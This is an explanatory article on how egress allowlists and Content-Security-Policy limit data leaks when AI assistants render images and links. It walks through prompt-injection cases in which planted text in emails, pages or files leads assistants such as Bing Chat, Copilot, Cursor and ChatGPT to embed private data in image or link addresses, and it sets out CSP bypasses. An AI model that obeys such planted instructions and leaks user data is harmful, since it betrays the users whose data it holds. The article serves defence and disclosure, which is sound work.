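# Egress allowlists against data leaks through content that AI assistants display

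## How displaying an assistant's answer can leak private data

Egress is outbound network traffic, and an egress allowlist is a predefined list of the destinations that a page, program or machine may contact. Software blocks requests to any other destination. Administrators kept such lists on company firewalls long before chatbots existed. Since 2023, developers of AI assistants have also needed them, because an assistant that has read a user's email or files can produce an answer that sends some of that data to a stranger just by appearing on the screen. Security specialists call the unauthorized transfer of private data exfiltration.

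### From the inbox to the server log

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The email assistant is an assistant application, a program that shows a language model's output and may run tools for it. The application fetches the messages and sends their text to the model along with the request. One message, from the user's bank, contains an account number. Another, from a stranger, contains instructions for the model to end the summary with an image whose address includes the account number.

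The stranger's passage is a prompt injection: text in an email, page or file that a model treats as instructions though the user did not write it. It can work because the request and the messages reach the model as one run of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model has no separate categories for data and instructions and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can train a model to give less weight to commands inside documents, or mark for it which parts are documents. He regards these methods as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks, and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

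If the model complies, it ends its summary with an image written in Markdown, a plain-text formatting notation, and puts the account number in the image's address. The application converts the Markdown to HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser requests the image from the stranger's server. This is an automatic fetch, a request sent without any user action. Web servers ordinarily log the addresses that visitors request, so the stranger can read the account number in the log. The data arrives with the request, so it leaks even if the server returns a blank image or an error.

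Every step here except the model's compliance is ordinary working behaviour. The stranger needed no password or malicious software, and the user only asked for a summary.

The example is close to attacks that researchers have demonstrated on real products. In 2023, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text on a web page could take over Microsoft's Bing Chat while a user had the page open. He recounts in *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that the image appeared a couple of conversation turns after the takeover, and his server received an encoded summary that included a secret from the page. Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a public record of such attacks, added a closer match in January 2026. When a user of the email assistant Superhuman AI asked for a summary of recent mail, an injection in one message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others,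 including financial, legal and medical ones, to a form that the attacker controlled. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the fault.

### Which parts of an address can carry data

A web address, or URL, has four parts that matter here. Take the address of an ordinary banner picture:

| Part | In the example | Purpose | Room for private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | https | Selects the protocol | None in practice, since only a few values work |
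| Host | pictures.example.net | Names the machine to contact | Some, because the owner of a domain can answer for any name placed in front of it |
| Path | /spring/banner.png | Names an item on that machine | Plenty |
| Query | size=large | Passes extra values to the machine | Plenty |

The path of a web address need not point to an existing file. The browser sends whatever characters the path contains, and the server's owner decides what to do with them. Attackers have put data in both the path and the query, which can each hold a lot of text. The Bing Chat demonstration used the query. In a May 2025 case from Willison's record, Omer Mayraz got GitLab's chatbot Duo to encode a private code change and place it in the path of an image address. An attack on Mistral's Le Chat, which researchers published in 2024, put keywords from the conversation into the path, separated by slashes so that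 they looked like nested folders.

An egress allowlist controls which hosts can receive a request, but not what the request contains. If a permitted host belongs to the assistant's maker, an account number in the query ends up in that company's log, which is undesirable but seldom amounts to theft. The allowlist prevents theft only if the attacker cannot read or otherwise extract the data from any host on the list.

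### Images load by themselves, links wait for a click

The same address can also appear in an answer as a link. A browser does not normally contact a link's destination until the user clicks, so the attacker must get the user to click. That may not be hard, because the attacker can influence the text around the link, and the user reads that text as the words of a trusted assistant. PromptArmor, a security firm, showed in August 2024 that Slack's AI search could answer a question about a stored key with a fake error message and a link to log in again. Clicking the link sent the key to an outside server. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes a Microsoft 365 Copilot case in which the link held data from the user's inbox in characters that do not show on a screen, so even a careful reader would have seen nothing odd in it. Microsoft fixed that fault in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar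 fault in its Q assistant by no longer rendering links.

Slack, Discord, Teams and similar chat programs fetch the page behind a link to show a preview of it. If an assistant posts its answer in one of these programs, any private data in a link in that answer leaks without a click, as it would with an image. The developer of an app that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its messages.

In May, The Hacker News (2026) reported that ChatGPT automatically fetched images whose addresses came from a page it had just summarised, and displayed the page's links as clickable, according to Andi Ahmeti of Permiso Security. Permiso described a hypothetical phishing attack, so the report does not show that anyone lost data this way. But the automatic image request is the same one researchers first complained about three years earlier.

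### Three conditions, and why the allowlist acts on the last

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three capabilities that together leave an assistant open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker can influence), and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. Removing any one of them stops this kind of attack.

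In principle, a developer can intervene in three places. The first, access to private data, is unattractive to remove because an email assistant needs it for most of what it does. The second, exposure to hostile text, is hard to prevent. Web pages, incoming mail, shared documents and support tickets all contain text written by other people, and even a system that reads none of them can receive hostile text through its user's clipboard. In 2023, Google's Vertex AI Studio had the image leak but no feature that pulled in outside content, so an attacker had to get the user to paste the text in. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* post rates the fault as medium severity for that reason.

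Willison calls the last of the three conditions, a route for data to leave, generally the easiest to remove. He says the vendors in the cases he has collected mostly blocked that route and did not stop the injections themselves. An egress allowlist is one way to block it. The model may still read the stranger's passage and write an image with the account number in its address, but the browser or another program doesn't send the request. This doesn't prevent every harm an injection can cause. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests, and warned on its help page that an injection could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of an answer.

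An alternative is for models to stop obeying instructions planted by attackers, and some recent evidence suggests that they might. In August 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation of auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which software approves each action instead of the user. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts drawn from 72 injection scenarios, and none succeeded against three current Claude models. Willison says he would love to believe that the problem is solved but wants more independent confirmation, and he describes an attack through a malicious software package that he doubts any version of auto mode could catch. He also objects to filters in general, because attackers will look for the 1% of attacks that a 99% effective filter misses. Even if the 720 attempts had been independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would be compatible with seeing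 none succeed (at the usual 95% level). They were not independent, because they came from 72 scenarios, and a real attacker can keep rewording after each failure.

### A rule that the model does not enforce

An allowlist offers a declarative rule rather than a high success rate. Its author states in advance which destinations are acceptable, and a separate program checks each request against that list. An instruction that forbids the model to send data to strangers is also written in advance, but the model has to apply it, and the model has just read the attacker's text. When the browser enforces an allowlist, nothing in the attacker's email can change the browser's decision, because the browser only checks whether the host of a requested image is on the list.

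Browsers have had a mechanism of this sort for years. Content-Security-Policy (CSP) is an HTTP response header, a line that a server sends with a page, and it tells the browser which sources the page may load from. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 2* (2014), a draft from the web's main standards body, calls it "a declarative policy" through which a site's authors state where they expect to load resources from. The draft is mainly concerned with a different danger, scripts that attackers inject into web pages, and it advises sites not to rely on CSP alone. It describes CSP as defence in depth, which reduces the harm after something else has failed, and names input validation and output encoding as the first line of defence.

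An assistant lacks half of that first line of defence, because there is no dependable way to check that an email contains no persuasive sentences. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attack can be reworded in infinitely many ways, and advises designers to put more of their effort into deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Microsoft (2025) lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences, along with detectors and techniques that mark untrusted text for the model. A declarative rule covers only the routes its author thought of, though it covers those every time.

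### The first reports and the first fixes

Prompt injection dates from 2022. Rehberger credits its discovery to the company Preamble, which reported it to OpenAI in May of that year, and its name to Willison. The image leak followed in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI and Microsoft had released chatbots to the public. Roman Samoilenko found it in ChatGPT at the end of March, using a one-pixel image, and Rehberger found it independently a few days later, as he acknowledges in his 2023 post *ChatGPT Plugins*.

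Rehberger reported the Bing Chat version to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and on 15 June the company told him it had been fixed. His old tests no longer worked, and he could see that Microsoft had introduced a CSP that let the page load images from only four hosts, all under bing.com. Microsoft could not easily have banned images altogether, because Bing Chat also generated pictures on request and had to display them. Rehberger noted that the fix might include other measures he could not see.

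Anthropic fixed the same fault differently in its assistant Claude. Rehberger reported it on 12 July 2023, and Anthropic closed the report on 26 July. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Claude stopped loading images automatically and showed a "Show Image" button instead, which made the image work somewhat like a link. Rehberger thought the fix imperfect. It ended the automatic leak, but later evidence on human approval is discouraging. In the study that Anthropic published with its auto mode figures, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command that the experimenters had slipped into a coding session. Opening a picture is not the same as approving a command, but it looks much more harmless.

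OpenAI was the slowest to act. Rehberger reported the problem to the company on 9 April 2023, and it marked the report "won't fix", as he notes in Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps*. ChatGPT's web version did not start checking image addresses before loading them until December.

By the end of 2024, Rehberger had found and reported the image leak in eleven products: Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude, Azure AI, Discord, GitHub Copilot Chat, and Google's Bard, Vertex AI, NotebookLM, AI Studio and Colab. He calls it one of the most common security faults in applications built on language models. His list covers only what he tested and reported, so it doesn't show what share of all assistants had the fault or how often criminals used it. But it includes products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and five from Google.

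## How a browser applies a Content-Security-Policy

Microsoft repaired Bing Chat in 2023 with a header that let the page load images from only four hosts. How much such a header protects depends on how the browser applies it, which W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) specifies step by step. Level 3 builds on Level 2, which W3C finalized in December 2016. W3C still classes Level 3 as a work in progress, although browsers have implemented parts of it for about a decade.

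### From the header to a directive

For an assistant application at assistant.example.com, the policy header might read:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src 'self' https://pictures.example.net/spring/
```

A semicolon separates the policy's two rules, called directives. Each directive has a name followed by a source list. The keyword 'self' stands for the page's own origin, meaning its scheme, host and port. This header therefore lets the page load images from the application's own server and from one folder on an image server, and everything else the page loads must come from the application's own server.

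Developers can also write the policy into the page itself, but the browser does not apply it to content earlier in the page. A second header, Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only, makes the browser record violations without blocking them. It is meant for testing a policy, and a site that sends only this header gets no protection from the policy. If a server sends two enforcing policies, a request must satisfy both, so adding a policy can only narrow what the page may do.

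When the page is about to load something, the browser looks at what kind of thing it is and picks the directive for that kind. These are the main ones:

| What the page requests | Directive | If the header lacks that directive |
|---|---|---|
| An image | img-src | default-src |
| A script file | script-src | default-src |
| A stylesheet | style-src | default-src |
| Sound or video | media-src | default-src |
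| Another page inside a frame | frame-src | child-src, then default-src |
| Data that a script asks for | connect-src | default-src |
| Submission of a form | form-action | No limit |

If the header contains img-src, the browser applies it to images and ignores default-src, even where default-src is stricter. If img-src is missing, the browser falls back to default-src. If both are missing, images can load from anywhere.

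A policy that looks strict can still leak data if one directive is missing or too permissive. W3C gives the example of a header that forbids all images, scripts and fonts but has no default-src, so data can still leave through other kinds of request. The opposite mistake is to combine a default-src that forbids everything with an img-src that accepts every host, which lets data leave through image requests.

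Pages can also ask the browser to prefetch a resource, which means loading it early because the user may need it soon. No directive is specific to prefetching. Under the 2026 draft, the browser allows a prefetch if the address matches any of the policy's lists, so a page can send prefetch requests to a host that the developer listed only for scripts. Without a default-src, the browser allows every prefetch.

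### Comparing an address with the source list

The browser then checks the request's URL against the source list, and one matching entry is enough to satisfy the directive. For an entry that names a host, it compares up to four parts of the URL (scheme, host, port and path).

The browser checks the scheme first. An https entry matches only HTTPS addresses, while an http entry matches both HTTP and HTTPS, because switching to HTTPS makes the connection safer. If an entry has no scheme, the browser uses the page's scheme.

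The host must match the one in the entry, ignoring case, unless the entry begins with an asterisk and a dot. Such an entry matches any subdomain of the domain that follows. For example, *.example.net covers pictures.example.net and a.b.example.net, but not example.net itself. A developer who uses a wildcard trusts everyone who can obtain a name under that domain, which is a large group if the domain belongs to a hosting company.

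An entry that names no port accepts only the usual one for the scheme, 443 for HTTPS.

An entry without a path covers the whole host. A path that ends in a slash covers everything below it, so /spring/ in the example admits /spring/banner.png. Any other path matches only that exact path.

A list can also contain a bare scheme, such as `https:`, or a lone asterisk. An image list with either of these does not protect against exfiltration, because an attacker's server can use HTTPS too.

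The browser checks a URL against an entry only as far as the path and ignores the query. An entry for /spring/banner.png therefore also allows that picture's address with an account number added as a query. So CSP cannot express an exact-URL rule, which allows only specific complete URLs.

The browser sends the request only if an entry matches. Otherwise, it treats the load as a network error and sends nothing to the address. The browser also checks the response, to catch a background script that has substituted a file from elsewhere, but that check would come too late to stop a leak through an image request.

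A developer can name an address to which the browser reports each violation. These reports can reveal an attack, since a summary wouldn't normally contain an image from an unfamiliar host. But under the draft, the browser reports the full blocked address, including its path and query, so the stolen account number ends up in the developer's error log, or with another company if one collects the reports.

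### Seven requests under one header

Suppose the page from assistant.example.com arrives with the header above, and its user does or sees the following.

| Case | Address | What the browser finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own image | assistant.example.com/icons/user.png | Matches 'self' | Sent |
| Allowed path | pictures.example.net/spring/banner.png | Matches the second entry | Sent |
| Wrong path on the allowed host | pictures.example.net/summer/banner.png | Host matches, path does not | Blocked |
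| Attacker's host | attacker.example/banner.png | No entry has this host | Blocked |
| Redirect to the attacker's host | A /spring/ address whose reply points to attacker.example | First address matches, second does not | First request sent, second blocked |
| Redirect within the allowed host | A /spring/ address whose reply points to /summer/banner.png | First address matches, and the host of the second matches | Both sent |
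| Clicked link | attacker.example/login | No directive applies | Sent |

The attacker's host is the case from the bank customer's inbox, and under this header the stranger's log stays empty.

A redirect is a server's reply that sends the requester to another URL. Browsers follow image redirects automatically, so checking only the first URL would be easy to get around. The browser therefore repeats the comparison for every URL in the chain. In the fifth case, pictures.example.net receives the first request and any data it carried, but the attacker's server receives nothing. The browser can only check requests that it makes itself. If the image server contacts the attacker from its own machines (a server-side fetch), CSP does not apply.

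In the sixth case, the browser loads through a redirect the same picture that it refused when the page requested it directly. This happens because, after a redirect, the browser still compares the scheme, host and port but ignores the path. Mozilla tests this in Firefox's source code. The test page first tries to load a script from a listed host under the wrong path, which the browser must block, and then reaches a wrong path through a redirect, which the browser must allow.

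The redirect can also start at any other address that the list accepts, including one on the application's own server. A path in a source list therefore restricts an attacker only if no listed host has a redirect that the attacker can point where they like. Developers who list a path on a large shared host to allow only their own folder may not know whether other hosts on their list have such a redirect.

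### Why the path stops counting after a redirect

This exception exists because an attacker can write a CSP. Any site can send any policy with its own pages, and the browser reports violations to the page. A hostile site can use those reports to learn about its visitors.

A social network at social.example might redirect each logged-in user from /me to their own profile, such as /users/anna. A hostile page could send a policy that allows images from social.example/me and social.example/users/anna, and then try to load /me as an image. The address doesn't need to return an image. If browsers checked the path after the redirect, the load would violate the policy for every logged-in visitor except Anna. The hostile page could detect whether a violation occurred and repeat the test with other names. Because browsers ignore the path after a redirect, the result is the same for everyone with a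 profile.

W3C credits the attack to Egor Homakov and describes the rule as a necessary compromise. The rule doesn't remove the leak completely, because the browser still checks the host after a redirect. A page can therefore detect a redirect to a host outside its list. If a site redirects logged-out visitors to a login service on another host, for example, a hostile page can detect whether a visitor is logged in. To limit the damage, the browser's violation report includes only the address the page originally requested, because the redirect's target might contain a session identifier.

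West calls this remaining leak "unfortunate but perhaps unavoidable" in *Connection Allowlists*, a draft for a separate header that would limit every connection a page makes. The exception weakens the path rule for an assistant's developer who writes an honest policy and wants it to be strict, and the developer gains nothing from it. Browsers apply it anyway because they cannot tell honest policies from hostile ones.

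### Links, lookups and connections outside the list

In the seventh case, the user clicks a link and the browser leaves the page. No directive in the 2026 draft covers this top-level navigation for ordinary links. The closest directives are frame-src, which limits the pages that can appear in a frame, and form-action, which limits where a form can send its contents. Because form-action does not fall back to default-src, a header that sets only default-src to 'none' still lets forms send data anywhere.

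Google's Chrome team tried to close the gap with a directive called navigate-to, which would have limited where a page could send its user by any means, including links, forms and scripts. Paicu (2018) proposed it that March in *Intent to implement and ship* and announced six days later that it had become part of the CSP specification. If the example header had included navigate-to, the browser could have blocked the click.

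The navigate-to proposal failed for much the same reason that the path rule exists. Links often redirect, so a useful navigate-to had to take some account of where the redirect ended, which could let the page learn something about that destination. A hostile site could use the directive to probe whether a visitor was logged in to another website or had a shopping cart open there. In October 2022, Ryan Reno wrote in the bug tracker of WebKit (2022), Safari's engine, that the editors had dropped the directive a few weeks earlier. He added that hardly any browser maker apart from Chrome had supported it and that Chrome's developers also wanted it removed. It never shipped in Chrome or Firefox, according to Mozilla's task for deleting it, *Remove (disabled by default) CSP directive `navigate-to`*, which also mentions the leak of redirect information.

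Even a working navigate-to would have suited some assistants badly, because an assistant that cites web pages has to link to hosts that its developer cannot list in advance. A company's internal assistant that links only to the company's own documents could easily have used it.

Data can also leak through name lookups. Before a browser can contact a host, it has to find the host's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS). The query normally passes through a resolver, often the internet provider's, to a DNS server that the domain's owner controls. The owner can see the full name in the query, including any private data placed in front of the domain. To save time, browsers look up some names in advance (DNS prefetching), and may do this for links on a page before anyone clicks them. CSP does not govern these lookups.

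CSP also has limited control over WebRTC, which browsers use to make direct connections for calls and data. The 2026 draft has a webrtc directive, but it only takes the values 'allow' and 'block', so a developer cannot list permitted destinations. A header that omits the directive leaves WebRTC open, whatever its default-src contains. West names both DNS prefetching and WebRTC as examples of what CSP fails to cover properly. WebRTC matters less than DNS prefetching for displayed answers, because only a script, not an image or link in a model's answer, can open a WebRTC connection.

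Browser extensions are mostly exempt as well. The draft advises browsers not to let a page's policy interfere with extensions, on the principle that users' choices about their own browser take priority over a site's. Chrome tries to allow what extensions insert into a page. An assistant that runs as an extension and writes its answers into the user's open page may therefore get no protection from that page's CSP.

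### Two studies from 2016

Researchers had measured how well CSP worked on ordinary websites long before anyone used it to contain a chatbot. Two 2016 papers are still the natural starting points, and both had discouraging results.

Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, examined allowlists for scripts. The four researchers, who worked at Google, used its search index of about 100 billion pages and found CSP on 1,680,867 hosts, with 26,011 distinct policies. They checked whether each policy would stop an attacker who had inserted something into the page from running a script there, an attack known as cross-site scripting.

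An attacker could easily get past 94.72% of the policies. In 90.63% of cases, the policy was ineffective because it allowed scripts written directly into the page or scripts from any host. The remaining 9.37% were stricter, but at least 51.05% of those also failed, because of subtler mistakes or because a listed host offered something an attacker could use.

An attacker can get around a list of allowed script hosts if one of those hosts has an address that returns a script containing text from the request. Websites used to offer such addresses so that other sites could load their data. The attacker puts their own code in the query, and the browser accepts the result as a script from a listed host. A copy of AngularJS on a listed host is also unsafe, because this popular library treats certain text on a page as instructions. Of the 15 domains that sites listed most often for scripts, 14 had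 an unsafe file or address. Weichselbaum and colleagues also warn that sites cannot rely on paths in a source list.

"CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!" concluded that nobody could maintain a secure script allowlist for a complex application. It proposed using a nonce instead, a random value that the server generates for each response and puts both in the header and on each legitimate script. An attacker who inserts a script does not know the value, so the browser does not run the script. The paper also proposed the keyword 'strict-dynamic', which lets scripts approved by nonce load further scripts.

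These percentages do not measure leaks through images. An attacker who can only insert an image cannot use the unsafe scripts on a listed host, because an image cannot run code. But image allowlists have the same underlying problem, which is that a developer lists a host while the danger lies in particular things on it that the developer often neither controls nor knows about. An image host is dangerous if it gives an attacker any way to read the requests it receives. Nonces, the remedy for scripts, do not help here, because under the 2026 draft browsers accept them for scripts and styles but not for images. Even if browsers did accept them for images, the application would presumably put the right nonce on the attacker's image too, because the application itself creates the image from the model's answer.

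According to the paper, someone who can run scripts in a page can bypass all the other directives, for instance by sending the browser to another address. An img-src list is therefore useful for an assistant only if the application also keeps scripts out of the answers it displays.

Van Acker, Hausknecht and Sabelfeld's *Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP* (2016) reports tests of twelve desktop and mobile browsers. The researchers generated a test page for every combination of protocol (HTTP or HTTPS), DNS prefetching configuration, HTML element meant to cause the leak, and method of inserting that element into the page. Each page's policy allowed the page's own scripts and forbade everything else. Each page contained a unique identifier and stayed open for five seconds while the researchers watched for that identifier on their own web and DNS servers.

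Three of the browsers did not support CSP. The other nine all leaked the identifier through DNS lookups in at least some configurations. Seven of the nine also sent ordinary web requests to the researchers' server when the page contained a prefetch instruction. The two exceptions were Safari on the desktop and on the iPhone.

Most of these leaks needed an HTML element that Markdown images and links don't produce. But in five of the browsers, including Chrome, Firefox and Safari, a plain link was enough, even if nobody clicked it. The researchers did not rate this as very serious. In their scenario the attacker wrote the link beforehand, so the DNS lookup revealed only that someone had opened the page and roughly where they were. The attacker had to run a script to put the visitor's own data into the domain name.

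With an assistant, however, the model composes the link after reading the user's mail, so it can do what the script did in 2016, and the weakest of the paper's three scenarios becomes a way to steal data. The risk is smaller in practice because browsers left automatic DNS lookups off by default on HTTPS pages, and any serious assistant now uses HTTPS. A site could also turn the lookups off with the X-DNS-Prefetch-Control header, and an explicit "off" was safer than the default because nothing later in the page could reverse it.

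The researchers also visited 879,407 pages from the 10,000 most popular domains. CSP was active on 31,364 of these pages, but only 1,322 of those, about 4%, had a policy strict enough to block a request to an attacker's server. Only 428 pages had both such a policy and DNS prefetching turned off.

Van Acker and colleagues attributed part of the problem to disagreement about CSP's purpose. The Mozilla researchers who introduced it had promised that visitors' data would go only to hosts that the site authorised. On W3C's mailing list, some experts later denied that stopping exfiltration had ever been a goal, and one thought it wasn't worth trying to block every route. Meanwhile, other researchers had built security tools on the assumption that CSP prevented exfiltration.

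### What has changed since 2016

The specification is now clearer about exfiltration, with a short section stating that CSP can reduce the risk if a developer uses it to list the servers a page may contact. Its formal list of goals still doesn't mention exfiltration. The researchers had suggested putting prefetching under default-src, and the draft now does so, in the loose form described above. They had also suggested a directive for DNS prefetching, which the draft lacks. Anne van Kesteren, who edits several of the web's core standards, wrote on the mailing list in September 2016 that he didn't understand why CSP left it out.

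Google's remedy for scripts became standard advice. The draft describes a "Strict CSP", which has a script-src built on nonces or hashes (fingerprints of approved scripts) and a base-uri directive that stops an attacker from changing how the page resolves its addresses. This defends against cross-site scripting much better than a list of hosts does, but it contains neither img-src nor default-src, so it doesn't limit images. An assistant application could follow the best current advice on scripts and still send the account number to the stranger's server. It also needs an image list, and lists still have their old weaknesses. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues followed the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains through the Internet Archive and found that attackers could get past lists that looked secure, because some of the listed domains had expired or contained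 a typing error. Anyone can register such a domain and so control a permitted destination.

The percentages from 2016 may not hold for current browsers, because the tests used Chrome 42 and Firefox 37, which have long been replaced. Current browsers may not all follow the 2026 draft either. In a Mozilla bug report, a developer notes that Firefox's code for matching hosts and schemes does not yet follow the specification's algorithm, and worries that no browser's code does. The differences probably matter little for a plain entry with a scheme and a full host name, but a developer whose policy depends on anything subtler has to test it in each browser that the application's users are likely to have.

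## Where the check on images and links takes place

A Content-Security-Policy works only in a browser, and only when a page is about to request something. By then, an assistant's answer has already passed through several programs, any of which could have blocked an attacker's image. The model's text goes first to the vendor's server, which sends it to the assistant application. There, a Markdown parser identifies headings, links and images, and a renderer displays the result. If the application runs in a browser, the browser checks each request against the page's policy. Some assistants instead deliver their answers through Slack, Telegram or email, where another company's program displays them.

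| Place of the check | What it can examine | What gets past it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the server | The answer as text | Images in a notation that the application understands and the filter doesn't | The assistant's vendor |
| Markdown parser | Every image and link in the parsed answer | Images that a later renderer creates, for instance from a diagram | The developer of each application (web, phone, desktop) |
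| CSP in the browser | The address of each request, however it arose | Clicked links, some name lookups, requests by other programs | Whoever serves the page |
| Messaging or email program | The finished message | Previews and outside images that it loads by design | The messaging company, with some settings for developers |

### Filtering text on the server

A vendor's applications all get their answers from its server, so one filter there covers the website, the phone app and old versions that users never updated. But the filter processes only text, and its developer has to predict how each application will display that text.

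The simplest filter searches for the characters that usually mark an image, but it can miss images written in other ways. Markdown lets an image use a label that points to an address elsewhere in the answer, and many parsers also accept HTML image tags. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, succeeded partly because Microsoft's filter missed a less common way of writing links. A broader pattern catches more, but it also damages harmless answers, such as one that teaches a beginner to add an image to a Markdown file.

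Code blocks are harder to check. A renderer shows their contents as plain characters, so a filter could skip them, but only if it identifies the same end for each block as the renderer does. Models often get these boundaries wrong. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of such mistakes, ran 19,128 model responses through the reference Markdown parser and three more lenient renderers. The displayed result was visibly corrupted in 94% of the cases where the benchmark had flagged a mistake, sometimes because text that should have stayed literal had spilled into the document. An image quoted inside a faulty block could presumably be rendered as an actual image in the same way.

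The four programs differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that established parsers mostly read text the same way and that a home-made pattern is the bigger danger. But the benchmark tested ordinary mistakes, and an attacker would look for the rare text that two parsers read differently.

Most assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that needs the complete answer must either keep the user waiting or run after the first part is already on the screen. The browser requests an image as soon as the page contains it, and deleting the image afterward doesn't undo the request. SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Search, exploited a gap of this kind. Checking each fragment as it arrives can miss an address that is split across two fragments. The filter can avoid both problems by holding back text from the point where an image might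 begin until the image markup is complete.

### Editing the parsed document

A parser turns Markdown into a tree. The bank customer's summary would become a paragraph containing text and an image, and the image would have an address and alternative text (a description for people who can't see the picture). A check at this stage reads the host from every image's address in the tree and compares it with the allowlist. If the host isn't listed, the application replaces the image with its alternative text.

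Filtering the parsed tree is safer than pattern matching because the filter and the display use the same interpretation of the answer. The parser converts any Markdown notation for an image into an image node in the tree. However, many parsers pass raw HTML through unparsed, so the application should drop it or parse it separately. The application must also display the edited tree directly. If a server converts the edited tree back to Markdown and sends it to a phone app with a different parser, the two parsers can interpret it differently.

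*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), which compares web attacks with attacks on language models, gives the general advice that developers should validate and neutralise a model's output before any other component uses it. For instance, they can escape HTML so that the browser shows a tag as text instead of acting on it. Escaping stops an injected script but not a Markdown image, because the application deliberately creates the image's HTML afterwards.

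### Diagrams and previews inside an answer

The parser's tree does not break down content written in another language. Cursor, an AI code editor, can display diagrams written in Mermaid, a notation that describes boxes and arrows in text. A Markdown parser treats such a diagram as a labeled code block. A separate renderer draws it and could put an image from any outside address into a box, where a check on Markdown images would not have found it.

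Rehberger reported the flaw to Cursor on 30 June 2025. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes two demonstrations. One leaked the notes Cursor had stored about its user, and the other leaked the API keys (passwords that programs use) in a project's configuration file. Rehberger noticed that the diagram appears automatically, so the user has no chance to see a large amount of data going out. Cursor settled on a fix within a week and released it on 29 July in version 1.3. The official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025), gives the flaw a medium score of 4.4 out of 10 but rates the possible loss of confidentiality as high.

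NVD's *CVE-2025-61589 Detail*, an October 2025 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that the first fix could still be bypassed and that version 1.7 closed the additional bypasses.

*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied eight coding agents, which it does not name, and found the same Mermaid fault in one. The vendor had already heard of the fault from someone else, so this may well be Cursor again. In the demonstration, the agent read a file outside the project folder, took an API key from it and drew a diagram that sent the key out, all without asking the user. Approval prompts did not help because coding agents commonly ask before they run a dangerous command, and displaying an answer doesn't count as running one.

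Microsoft 365 Copilot had a milder version of the problem, because the user had to click a link. According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, Adam Logue found that an injection could make Copilot draw a Mermaid diagram styled as a button, with a link that carried data from the user's email. By September 2025 Microsoft had removed clickable links from Copilot's diagrams.

Later that year Rehberger found a similar gap in a Copilot feature that previews HTML pages inside the chat. According to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the preview removed image tags, but a stylesheet could still load a background picture or a font from an outside server. Copilot showed the HTML code first, and opening the preview seemed to require a click until Rehberger found that he could include a request for the preview in the injection. In his demonstration, a user opened a shared Word document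 and typed a greeting, and the contents of one of the user's emails went out in the address of a font. He reported the problem on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft marked it as fixed on 5 March 2026.

The preview's sanitizer removed what its developers thought was dangerous. A sanitizer based on an allowlist would keep only the listed elements and style properties and remove everything else, including fonts.

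### Front ends without a policy, and policies that change with the page

A browser applies a CSP to a font or a picture in a diagram just as it does to an ordinary image, so the policy can catch what the earlier checks miss. Some chat front ends have no CSP. For *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend*, veganmosfet built a chatbot in December 2025 with Dify, an open-source platform for building applications on language models. The chatbot answered questions from a small set of PDF files, one of which contained hidden instructions. It had no CSP by default and displayed images from any host, and the test leaked the user's name from the chat.

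HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat application, also loaded images from anywhere. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* describes a test in which a user uploaded a quarter's financial figures, added a web page of customer reviews and asked how to win back one unhappy reviewer. The page contained a hidden prompt injection, and the figures leaked when the application loaded a one-pixel image. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 1 December 2025 and published it after Hugging Face's security team did not reply.

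With self-hosted software such as Dify, the default settings matter a great deal, because the person who installs it may know nothing about image leaks and the developer doesn't control the server that sends the header.

Embedding an assistant in other sites splits the responsibility in the same way. The browser applies the policy of the page it displays, and Rehberger found that Copilot ran under different policies in SharePoint Online, Excel Online and Microsoft's own chat page. Some were far looser than others, and they restricted fonts less than images. He concludes that a CSP was not a reliable boundary for Copilot, and that companies selling embeddable assistants need to tell customers which policy the assistant depends on. Otherwise a customer can paste a safe widget into a page whose header allows everything. A vendor can avoid this by putting the assistant in a frame served from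 the vendor's own host, because the framed page is then served with its own header.

### Phone and desktop apps

CSP doesn't apply to an app that displays answers with the phone's own text and image components, because the app isn't a web page. ChatGPT's protection worked differently, but it didn't cover the iPhone app either. When OpenAI began checking image addresses in December 2023, the web application sent each address to OpenAI's servers and waited for a decision. The security firm Tenable describes the same procedure for links. The servers could only check addresses that an application sent them, and the iPhone app didn't send any.

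Rehberger warned at the time that other applications would need the check too. In 2024 the macOS and Android apps still lacked it. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* shows that the gap became much more serious once ChatGPT could remember things between conversations. A prompt injection on a web page could store instructions in that memory that made the macOS app send the attacker everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT replied, including in later conversations. Rehberger reported the complete attack in June 2024, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September. The fix only stopped leaks through images, and a web page could still plant false memories.

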